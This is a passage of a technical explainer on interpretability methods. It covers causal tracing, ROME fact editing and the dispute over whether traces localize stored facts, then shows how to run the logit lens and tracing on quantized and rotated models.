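The paper compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size to find an architectural cause, but none of them consistently separated the two patterns. Some models also differed from others in their family, such as GPT-2 Large, where early attention contributed as well, so a model's family is only a rough guide to its trace.

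### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, restoring a layer's output does not show which experts caused the effect. Lu and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. They selected 256 facts per model, used half to choose a layer and expert, and tested that choice on the other half. They added noise to the subject but restored outputs only at the last prompt token, so their results do not cover the early site.

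In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90, roughly a sixth of what the noise had removed. One expert accounted for 51.4% of this gain on average. Inserting that expert's contribution from an unrelated fact instead changed the logit difference by only −0.03, so the effect was specific to the fact. However, restoring the expert never made the correct answer the model's top prediction.

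In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46. The best candidate expert did worse than the other active expert in the same layer. Together, the two experts reproduced the layer's effect and did better than randomly chosen pairs by 0.30. The study covered only two models, which differ in many ways, so its results cannot show why the models contrast.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models need a modified procedure. Park and Jo append eight mask tokens to the prompt and read the answer at the first mask. Because attention runs in both directions, noise on the subject also reaches earlier tokens. Restoring the first "The" may therefore have an effect, so that token can no longer be used to check the code.

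Differences in confidence do not explain why the early site is weaker in these models. Within narrow bands of clean probability, LLaDA's peak was still only 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. A gradient-based method and one that zeroes the MLPs gave similar layer profiles, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the MLP effect peaked at the first subject token, which is a reason to trace every subject token.

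### Recommended settings

For a factual prompt such as the Eiffel Tower one, the following settings are a reasonable starting point.

1. Swap the subject for another with the same number of tokens and a different answer, and repeat with several replacements. This keeps the model on ordinary text. If no suitable subject exists, use noise at three standard deviations, average over several draws and report the total effect.
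2. Use logit difference as the main measure, divided by the total loss, and plot probability next to it. Logit difference can reveal components that suppress the answer, and dividing by the total loss makes runs with different amounts of damage easier to compare.
3. Restore single layers first. If the effects are too small to see, try windows of three and five, and report the width as a share of the model's depth.
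4. Keep only facts that the model gets right under several paraphrases, and exclude those that the subject's name gives away. Otherwise the average may mix recall with guessing. When comparing groups of facts, match their clean probabilities.
5. Trace at least three phrasings of each fact and report the range of peak layers, since one phrasing can suggest more precision than the method has.
6. Trace attention and MLP outputs separately at every subject token, then sever or zero the most important ones. Restoration alone may credit a component that only passes on the subject's identity. A small effect from zeroing is weaker evidence, because other components can compensate.
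7. Choose the peak layer on half of the facts and measure its effect on the other half, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be too high.
8. As a control, insert the same component's output from an unrelated fact. If this also restores "Paris", the effect is not specific to the Eiffel Tower.

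## Whether a traced site is where the fact is stored

Suppose a trace with these settings points clearly to the MLP outputs at "Tower" in the middle layers. The main evidence that the weights of these MLPs store the fact comes from editing them. If the weights hold the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, the right change to them should make the model answer "Rome".

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

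Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this. ROME changes a single matrix W, which projects one MLP's expanded vector back down to the length of the residual stream. They treat W as a memory that takes a key and returns a value. The key k_s is the vector that reaches W at the last subject token, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. The value v_new is an MLP output that would make the model answer "Rome". An optimizer searches for this vector while the weights stay fixed, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones. The edit is then

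W_new = W + (v_new − W k_s) (C⁻¹k_s)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k_s)ᵀ k_s)

where C describes how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k_s gives exactly v_new. Any other key gets a share of the same change, and the share depends on how closely it resembles k_s. Suppose keys have two entries, C is the identity matrix and k_s is (1, 0). The output for the key (0, 1) then stays the same, while the output for (0.6, 0.8) moves by 60% of the full change.

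On 10,000 records from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before a ROME edit and 99.8% after. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited prompt is weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues rely more on a harder test with false statements. In that test, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without spreading to other subjects, while each rival method did badly on one or the other. Meng and colleagues conclude that middle-layer MLPs play an important role in storing facts.

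A single edit can also severely damage the model if the denominator in the formula becomes abnormal. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose 50-fold. The edit's subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, a known trigger for such failures.

### Do traces show where to edit?

If a trace shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Meng and colleagues compared tracing effects and editing success only as averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completes correctly.

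They restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token, as a share of the lost probability. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and computed a rewrite score:

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98.

At layer 6, the default layer for editing GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. For many facts the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, but editing inside that range still worked.

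The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. An edit at "Tower" in the last layer was almost certain to fail, because no later attention layer can carry the change to "of". Most of the variance probably comes from that one layer, and scores at the other layers were so uniformly high that there was little variation for tracing to predict.

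However, this ceiling cannot fully explain the result. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they scored edits on paraphrases or on similar subjects, switched to GPT-2 XL or zsRE, or replaced tracing with a method that zeroes states. They also tried other editing goals, including some closer to what a trace does.

| Editing goal | Subject | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|---|
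| Error injection | Clean | Raise the probability of a false answer, "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Produce the answer that the model gave with a noisy subject |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Raise the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Raise the probability of "Spain" |

They tested these goals with ROME, with MEMIT (a version of ROME that spreads the edit over several layers), and with fine-tuning of one or five layers. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more room for tracing to help, but adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. The relationship was clearest when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, which has the same noisy subject as causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by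 tracing.

### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues interpret a trace as showing which states carry the fact during a run, and an edit as showing where one can intervene to change the answer. They do not conclude that the traces are wrong. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates over five or ten other layers. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

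The result partly fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP could store a given fact. If so, it should be possible to insert a new fact in many layers, whichever layers hold the old one. A successful edit would then be poor evidence of where the old fact is stored. The two papers also differ on how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that reordering layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, and for that reason call their own override explanation surprising.

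An example from Benz and colleagues suggests that a model does not retrieve an edited fact the same way it retrieved the original. They edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, "South" first became the logit lens's top prediction at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24. Causal tracing pointed to layer 7 rather than 17 for this fact, but editing layer 7 gave similar results. This is a single fact, and optimizing strongly for "Germany" could make it readable early even if the edit were made where the fact is stored.

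### Changing an answer through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda propose a mechanism for this mismatch. They studied a variant of activation patching that replaces a state's value along only one direction. Such a patch can change the answer by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore always x. The first hidden value is disconnected, since its weight is 0. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

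Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the hidden values for an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third value, which normally carries the signal, stays at 1. The patch works because the disconnected value differs between the two inputs and the dormant value changes the output, so its success could wrongly suggest that this direction is where the network represents its input.

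MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP projects 3,072 numbers down to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions before that projection have no effect on the output. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in the MLPs that changed the answer for the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the projection discards. Patching the whole MLP activation, which should work at least as well if the MLP carries the fact, had a negligible effect.

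They also showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL has almost the same effect as an intervention along a single direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction reduced the rewrite score to less than 0.001. ROME could therefore succeed in an MLP that has nothing to do with the original fact, which would explain the findings of Hase and colleagues. However, the match is approximate, and the range does not include layer 17, where ROME usually edits this model.

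In a task where the model chooses between two names, researchers found a direction that could change its answer even in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Random weights cannot store anything the model learned, so changing an answer by intervening at a site does not show that the site's weights store the original information.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these misleading successes an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label and regard the effects as a normal result of how networks spread information across many dimensions.

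Their main objection is that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third hidden value of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the faithful one. Patching that value alone changes the output from 1 to 5. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only along the connected part raises the output to just 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the faithful direction fails the test too. Losing most of the effect when the disconnected part is removed therefore does not prove an illusion.

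Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiment on facts because it fitted each direction to one pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the second prompt's answer. They recommend training on many facts and testing on different ones.

This criticism seems right, but it also applies to ROME, which fits v_new to a single new fact. Because an optimizer can find a vector for "Rome" in almost any layer, its success is little evidence of how the model used to find "Paris". The negligible effect of patching the whole MLP is separate evidence that the MLP did not carry the fact, and the toy calculation does not undermine it. The two sides largely agree about the MLP in the name task, since Wu and colleagues also found that it held almost no information about the names' positions.

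The dispute is about patches along selected directions. An ordinary causal trace restores a whole state or sub-layer output that the model produced in the clean run, so it cannot combine parts of two runs within one vector.

### Random sites as a control

An experiment on truthfulness shows that a false localization can look convincing. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used TruthfulQA and Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they trained a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

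The initial evidence for these heads looked strong. Wang and Veitch added a vector to each selected head's output, pointing from the average for false answers toward the average for true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful and informative, while doing the same to random sets of 16 heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference was significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

Wang and Veitch then replaced this simple vector with an edit trained to favor true answers over false ones. With these edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did many of the same random sets. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five worked equally well, and none of the five had an accurate classifier.

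The selected heads' apparent advantage came largely from the weak editing method, which used the same kind of data used to select the heads. They kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter for the probabilities the model assigns to answers, rather than for the text it generates, but caution that the evidence is not rigorous.

Truthfulness is a broad behavior and may be much easier to change from many places than a single fact about the Eiffel Tower. Still, the control is easy to apply to facts by running equally well-optimized edits at other sites. The traced site counts as special only if editing it works better than editing the others.

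### Knowledge neurons and grammar

The knowledge neuron thesis makes a more specific claim about storage, that models recall facts through MLP weights that act as a key-value memory. Dai and colleagues, who coined the term "knowledge neuron" in 2022, argued that a fact depends on as few as two to five MLP neurons. They found these neurons by using gradients to estimate how much each one contributes to the answer. Setting them to zero made the answer less probable.

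Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar, looking for neurons in BERT responsible for the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". The search found one neuron for all the noun pairs with "these" or "those", and another for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". By several measures, grammar was as localized as facts, and in the same upper layers.

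Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which usually appears with plural nouns but does not require them. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a grammatical rule. Zeroing neurons also had little effect on the model's choices, reversing at most 5.2% of them. In the tests they cite on facts, editing neurons produced the desired answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

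In tests by Niu and colleagues, ROME produced the desired answer at least 96% of the time, but its edits were narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge.

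That conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge. If a model stores "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" as separate associations, editing one should leave the other unchanged. The failed reversal would then be evidence against a single location for the whole fact, but not against MLPs storing one direction of it. The results for grammar are a more direct problem for the method, because finding a few high-scoring neurons does not show that they store facts specifically.

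Niu and colleagues also ran causal traces on grammatical agreement, where the early and late sites were no longer distinct, and they report that many factual traces also lack a clear division between the two. They agree with Hase and colleagues about the traces but dispute their suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change a model's behavior. Niu and colleagues argue that current methods fail because they edit only the MLPs, and that a fuller account including attention could still lead to better edits.

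### Recall in several steps

Geva and colleagues describe recall as a process spread over several components. They studied about 1,200 correctly answered prompts each in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and identified three steps:

1. Subject enrichment: early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the state at "Tower".
2. Relation transfer: attention brings information about the question, such as "city of", to the last position.
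3. Attribute extraction: attention in the upper layers uses that information to select "Paris" from the enriched state at "Tower".

One piece of evidence for the first step is that removing early MLP outputs stripped most subject-related words from later readings at this token. The subject's embeddings alone could not account for these words. In GPT-2, only about 19% of the top 50 words for even the best token embedding of a typical subject were related to it, compared with close to 50% for the enriched state.

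For the other two steps, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout. They set the attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions to zero, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Unlike a trace, which finds states that can restore the answer, a knockout shows when information has to move. Blocking attention to the non-subject words lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking attention to the subject did. This order of layers was the same when the question came before the subject in the prompt, so it does not simply follow word order.

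They then limited what the last position could attend to and counted again how often an attention output had the answer as its top token.

| What the last position could attend to | Prompts with the answer on top |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4% |
| Everything except the non-subject words | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |

Extraction therefore needs both the subject and the question. To test whether it also needs enrichment, Geva and colleagues replaced the subject states that the later attention layers read with states from early in the model. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Using early states for the other words reduced it much less, which suggests that the model finishes processing those words sooner.

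Attention heads seem to store some of the facts. In GPT-2, direct links between subjects and answers were spread over the weights of 150 heads, and the most frequently used heads contained hundreds of them. Geva and colleagues found such links somewhat more often in GPT-J, for 39.3% of extractions.

The three steps are an average pattern. For 10.2% of the prompts where the answer ranked first in an MLP output, it did not rank first in any attention output. The knockouts also don't rule out that information moved between positions before the blocked layers. And the sample includes any prompt the model got right, so some answers may be guesses like those Saynova and colleagues found among supposedly known facts.

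This account helps explain why edits succeed in many layers. If upper-layer attention reads from the state at "Tower", any earlier MLP that writes a strong enough "Rome" vector there can change what it reads, even if other layers originally supplied "Paris".

### Which claims about location hold up

Good evidence supports the claim that a state carries information the answer depends on. Restoring the state at "Tower" brings "Paris" back, and blocking attention to the subject makes "Paris" much less likely. Because these tests have different weaknesses, together they are stronger evidence than either is alone. The work on editing does not contradict this claim, and Hase and colleagues accept it.

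The claim that particular weights hold the fact is much harder to establish. ROME alone is not enough evidence, because similar edits work in layers where the trace shows little effect. Removing the MLP outputs is better evidence because it tests what the original weights contribute. But it covers ten layers at once and removes everything else those MLPs do, which may include combining "Eiffel" and "Tower" into one subject. In a convincing test, damaging a small set of weights would make the model lose the tower's city but keep its height and architect, and equal damage elsewhere would not have the same effect.

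The evidence least supports the claim that a fact is stored in one place. In GPT-2, subject information builds up over many MLPs, and some attention heads also contain links to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports that early attention plays a larger role in Qwen models. An individual fact might still be stored in a small part of the model, but a peak in a trace is not enough to show this.

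## Preparing a quantized model for the lens and the trace

A quantized copy of a model has the same layers as the original and hidden states of the same length, so code for the logit lens and causal tracing often runs on it without changes. The results can still be misleading because rounding changes what the neurons compute, some quantization methods rotate the hidden states, and the copy gets some facts wrong that the original gets right.

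### How rounding changes a neuron

In its simplest form, quantization moves each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. For a grid centered on zero with N bits per weight, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, give the distance between grid points as

step = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04 and receives the inputs 1, 3, 1 and 1. The weighted sum is 0.70 − 0.93 + 0.12 − 0.04 = −0.15. Rounding the weights changes this sum as follows.

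| Bits | Step | Weights after rounding | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | – | 0.70, −0.31, 0.12, −0.04 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.0055 | 0.700, −0.309, 0.121, −0.039 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7, −0.3, 0.1, 0 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.7, −0.233, 0.233, 0 | +0.23 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | +0.70 |

At 4 bits the sum is off by a third but still negative. At 2 bits the only levels are −0.7, 0 and 0.7, so three of the four weights round to zero and the sum turns positive. In many MLPs the sign of such a sum largely determines whether a neuron is active. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that sign flips are common in 2-bit models.

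Quantizers usually set a separate step size for each group of weights, often 128 per group, so one large weight makes the grid coarser for its whole group. If a weight of 2.8 shared a group with the four weights above, the 4-bit step size would be 0.4 and the weight of 0.12 would round to 0.

### GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes

Three methods account for most of the quantized models in the experiments on factual recall. Each improves on plain rounding in a different way.

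*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset each error. It needs calibration text to estimate the inputs the layer usually receives. With the 2-bit grid, and the inputs above as the only calibration data, GPTQ would turn the four weights into 0.7, 0, 0 and −0.7. The sum is then 0, much closer to −0.15 than plain rounding gets. However, the last weight has moved from −0.04 to −0.7, so the neuron's output could be very wrong for other inputs. Real calibration uses far more data (Zhou and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens), but a single weight in a GPTQ copy may still differ from the original by more than rounding alone would explain.

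AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) scales up the weights that multiply the largest inputs before rounding them, and scales those inputs down to match. In the example, it might double −0.31 to −0.62 and halve the input from 3 to 1.5. On the 2-bit grid, −0.62 rounds to −0.7, so the sum is 0.7 − 1.05 = −0.35, which has the right sign. In OPT-6.7B, rounding to 3 bits raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Doubling just the 1% of weight channels with the largest inputs brought it down to 11.92.

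The bitsandbytes library rounds the weights when it loads a model and needs no calibration text. Its 4-bit mode often uses NF4, a format with unevenly spaced levels. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains that this spacing makes every level equally likely if the weights follow a bell curve. The 8-bit mode keeps unusually large activations, and the weights that multiply them, in 16 bits.

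### Weight-only and activation quantization

W4A16 means that a model has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) explains that when only the weights are quantized, the software converts them back to high precision before each multiplication. The hidden states are therefore ordinary 16-bit vectors, although the weights that produced them are less accurate.

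A W4A4 copy also rounds the activations that enter each multiplication. Activations are harder to round well than weights because a few can be ten or more times the typical size, which stretches the rounding grid for all the others. QuaRot returns the results to 16 bits before adding them to the residual stream, so a lens on the stream reads a more precise vector than the next weight matrix receives. Tracing has the same mismatch because the copy rounds a restored clean state again before using it.

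Lin and colleagues classify the 8-bit mode of bitsandbytes as W8A8, meaning that it quantizes both weights and activations to 8 bits. An 8-bit and a 4-bit copy from this library therefore differ in more than the number of bits per weight.

### Three questions about reliability

"Do the tools work on quantized models?" can mean three things, each of which calls for a different comparison.

| Question | Who needs the answer | What to compare |
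|---|---|---|
| Does the tool describe the compressed model correctly? | An auditor of a deployed copy | The tool's readings and the effects of interventions, all on that copy |
| Do findings about the original hold for its compressed copy? | A team deploying a copy of a well-studied model | Both models, starting from the components found in the original |
| Do findings about a compressed copy hold for the original? | A researcher who lacks the memory to run the original | Both models, starting from the components found in the copy |

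Findings about a quantized copy can differ from findings about the original model. A trace might correctly show that a badly damaged copy no longer recalls facts at the last subject token, even though the original still does.

The direction of the comparison matters as well. Suppose tracing finds 10 important attention heads in the original and 20 in the copy, with 8 in common. Then 80% of the findings about the original hold for the copy, but only 40% of the findings about the copy hold for the original.

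Inseq analyzes GPT-2 XL using an 8-bit copy, on the assumption that findings from the copy also hold for the original. Researchers who work this way often cannot run the original at scale, but they can usually check a few prompts on it with slower or rented hardware.

### What to check before running the tools

The first step is to list which parts of the quantized model have fewer bits. A layer in a Llama-style model has seven large weight matrices, four in attention and three in the MLP, and these are the parts usually quantized. In Llama 3 8B, the MLP matrices hold 80.8% of these weights by Jokar's count, so most of the rounding happens in the sub-layers associated with factual recall in causal tracing. Developers often leave the embeddings, normalization and unembedding in high precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, stores its experts in 4 bits but uses more bits for its attention,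 router, embeddings and unembedding.

If quantization leaves the unembedding unchanged, any difference between the logit lens readings of the original and quantized models must come from the hidden states or the final normalization. If quantization rounds the unembedding, decoding the same saved hidden state with both matrices shows how much of the difference comes from the unembedding.

The next step is to check what the hooks return. A hook is a small function that reads or overwrites a value during a run. A hook on a layer's output normally gets ordinary numbers, but reading a quantized weight matrix directly may return packed integer codes, which one must convert back before analyzing the weights. Fast inference software also merges operations and may not expose the values in between, such as the separate outputs of attention and the MLP. A simple test is to read a state and write it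 back unchanged, which should leave the model's output exactly the same.

AWQ software usually builds the inverse scaling into the preceding operation, so some activations within a layer of the quantized copy may be half the size of those in the original, with no loss of information. The residual stream keeps its scale, so it is safer to compare.

The logit lens and ordinary causal tracing do not use gradients. Training a tuned lens requires gradients only through the model's final normalization and unembedding, because the hidden states are fixed inputs to the lens. The J-lens and attribution patching need gradients through every layer after the one being examined, and some fast software for running quantized models does not provide them.

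Weight-only quantization still allows such gradients, since the dequantized weights act as ordinary constants. For example, Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, computed gradient-based scores for neurons in 4-bit and 8-bit models. When activations are rounded, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a value usually doesn't change what it rounds to. Software can substitute an approximate gradient, but attribution patching then needs checking against real patches even more than usual.

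If only the weights were quantized, converting them all back to 16 bits and loading them into the ordinary version of the model avoids most of these problems. The weights keep their rounding errors, so the model computes the same function as the quantized copy, apart from small differences in arithmetic, and the usual hooks and gradients work. This gives up the memory savings, so it suits an auditor better than a researcher with a small graphics card.

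### Rotated hidden states

Rotation is another way to deal with very large activations. Rotating the vector (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7), which has the same length but no outlier. SpinQuant and QuaRot apply one rotation to the whole residual stream and build it into the surrounding weights, so that the model's output would stay the same without rounding.

Let R be the rotation matrix, h a hidden state in the original and W the original unembedding, with the learned scale of the final normalization already multiplied into it. The rotated copy then has

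h' = R h

W' = W Rᵀ

Rᵀ reverses the rotation, so RᵀR is the identity matrix. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so for a normalization that only divides by the vector's size, norm(R h) = R norm(h). The copy's logits are therefore

W' norm(h') = W Rᵀ R norm(h) = W norm(h)

The logit lens works at every layer of a rotated copy if it uses the copy's own normalization and unembedding. In the earlier toy example, a 90-degree rotation turned the state (2, 1) into (−1, 2), and the original unembedding then gave "Rome" the highest logit. The matching unembedding has the rows (0, 1) for "Paris", (−1, 0) for "Rome" and (1, −1) for "the". It gives logits of 2, 1 and −3, the same as the original model's.

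The same problem affects patching. Copying the original state (2, 1) directly into the rotated model gives logits of 1 for "Paris", −2 for "Rome" and 1 for "the", so "Paris" and "the" tie for the highest logit. The correct state to insert is R h. Patching from the rotated copy to the original requires applying Rᵀ instead. If the researcher forgot this step, a failed patch between the two models is not evidence of lost knowledge.

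Trained lenses need converting too. A tuned lens with matrix A and vector b becomes R A Rᵀ and R b, and the J-lens matrix J becomes R J Rᵀ. If the developers did not publish R, one can usually estimate it by comparing the two embedding matrices, because every token's starting vector in the copy is R times its vector in the original. The same comparison is a quick test for rotation, since the copy is probably not rotated if most tokens' vectors point in nearly the same direction as they do in the original.

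Some methods that use rotations leave the residual stream in its original coordinates. *QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) rotates each weight matrix before rounding but undoes the rotation within the same linear layer when the model runs. The ordinary unembedding therefore still works, and states can be copied directly between the original and quantized models. SpinQuant and QuaRot, by contrast, can apply further rotations inside the attention and MLP sub-layers. Depending on where the hook is, an entry that represents one neuron in the original model may then be a mixture of many neurons in the quantized one.

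GPT-2 requires an extra step because its normalization also subtracts the mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this treats one direction, the vector of all ones, differently from the others, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by first moving the mean subtraction into the neighboring weight matrices. The converted model's hidden states then always have zero mean, so one must subtract the mean from an ordinary GPT-2 state before applying R and copying it into a rotated version.

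### Comparing the models on the same facts

If researchers trace each model on the facts that it answers correctly, the two averages cover different facts.

Suppose the original model answers 100 well-known facts and 50 obscure ones correctly. Restoring the state at the last subject token recovers 70% of the lost probability for the well-known facts and 40% for the obscure ones, so the average is 60%. The quantized copy behaves identically on the well-known facts but gets all the obscure ones wrong, so its average covers only the well-known facts and is 70%. Quantization seems to have strengthened the site, but it has only removed the obscure facts from the sample.

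To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues take the facts that each original model answers correctly and sort them by whether its 4-bit GPTQ copy also gets them right.

| Model | Correct in the original | Also correct at 4 bits | Wrong at 4 bits | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,777 | 5,661 | 2,116 | 27.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6,375 | 5,601 | 774 | 12.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,294 | 3,787 | 507 | 11.8% |
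| Qwen3-8B | 4,055 | 3,558 | 497 | 12.3% |

Facts that both models answer correctly are the fairest basis for comparing where they recall facts. Facts that the quantized copy has lost are better for studying what went wrong, but they are not a random sample. If the original gave "Paris" only slightly more probability than "Rome", almost any disturbance can change the answer. Results for the lost facts therefore need to be compared with the original's results on the same facts. An ordinary trace of the copy is also less informative on these facts, because its clean run does not produce the correct answer.

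These two groups leave out facts that only the copy answers correctly. There may be some, because Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Through a Compressed Lens* that quantization occasionally improves factual recall. Reporting their number helps show whether the copy has mainly lost knowledge or has also changed its answers to borderline questions in both directions.

### Comparing effects of different sizes

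Even on the same facts, a quantized copy is often less confident. Next to the earlier full-precision trace at "Tower", a 4-bit copy might give these results:

| | Full precision | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probability of "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted probability | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Restored probability | 0.52 | 0.264 |
| Total effect | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Indirect effect | 0.42 | 0.204 |
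| Share of loss regained | 60% | 60% |

The indirect effect is less than half as large in the copy, so the cell would look much paler on a heat map with the same color scale. But restoring the state recovers the same share of what the noise removed in both models. The shares calculated from log-probabilities are also almost equal, at 79% and 78%.

Zhou and colleagues report raw gains in probability, so paler maps for a quantized model in their paper could partly reflect its lower confidence. The share alone, however, would hide that the copy's clean probability has halved, so it is best to report the clean probability, the total effect and the share together. Total effects close to zero make the share unreliable and are more common in damaged models, so one should set a minimum total effect in advance and apply it to both models.

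The noise should also be the same in both runs. If the copy has unchanged embeddings, using the same random seed and noise level is enough. For a rotated copy, each noise vector must also be multiplied by R.

### Controls for a comparison

An 8-bit copy provides an easy test of the whole procedure, because it should usually behave much like the original. Zhou and colleagues found that the logit lens curves for 8-bit and full-precision models nearly overlapped, and Wang and colleagues found that 8-bit copies made with GPTQ and bitsandbytes recalled facts about as well as the originals. If an 8-bit copy gives a very different map from the original, a mistake in the code is a more likely explanation than lost knowledge. However, Singh and Sajjad report a 17% drop in accuracy for an 8-bit copy of Phi-2 on classifying film reviews, so checking the copy's accuracy first is worthwhile.

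The 8-bit copy also helps show whether a difference grows as precision falls. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Singh and Sajjad's method identified 816 important neurons at 16 bits, 439 at 8 bits and 700 at 4 bits. The much larger drop at 8 bits casts doubt on the conclusion one might draw from the 16-bit and 4-bit models alone, that coarser rounding modestly reduces the count. The count may be unstable, or it may depend on differences between the library's two modes.

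Tracing the original model twice with different noise shows how much the maps vary when precision stays the same. A difference between the original and the quantized copy means little unless it is larger than that variation. Quantization can also involve chance. Liu and colleagues quantized LLaMA-2 7B to W4A4 with 100 different random rotations, and the best copy's average accuracy on reasoning tasks was 13 points higher than the worst's. GPTQ's output depends on the sample of calibration passages. Making a second copy with a different seed helps separate the effect of 4-bit precision from the peculiarities of one set of rounded weights.

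A trained lens needs its own control because rounding may shift the hidden states away from those it was trained on. Comparing the original lens with a new one fitted to the quantized model can reveal such a shift.

A new tuned lens can also mislead, because it is trained to match the quantized copy's own output. If the copy outputs "the" for every prompt, the lens will learn to predict "the" even from hidden states that still encode "Paris". Training the lens to match the original model's output would avoid this, but the lens might then learn to repair damage that the copy's later layers cannot.

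## What the tools show in 4-bit and 2-bit models

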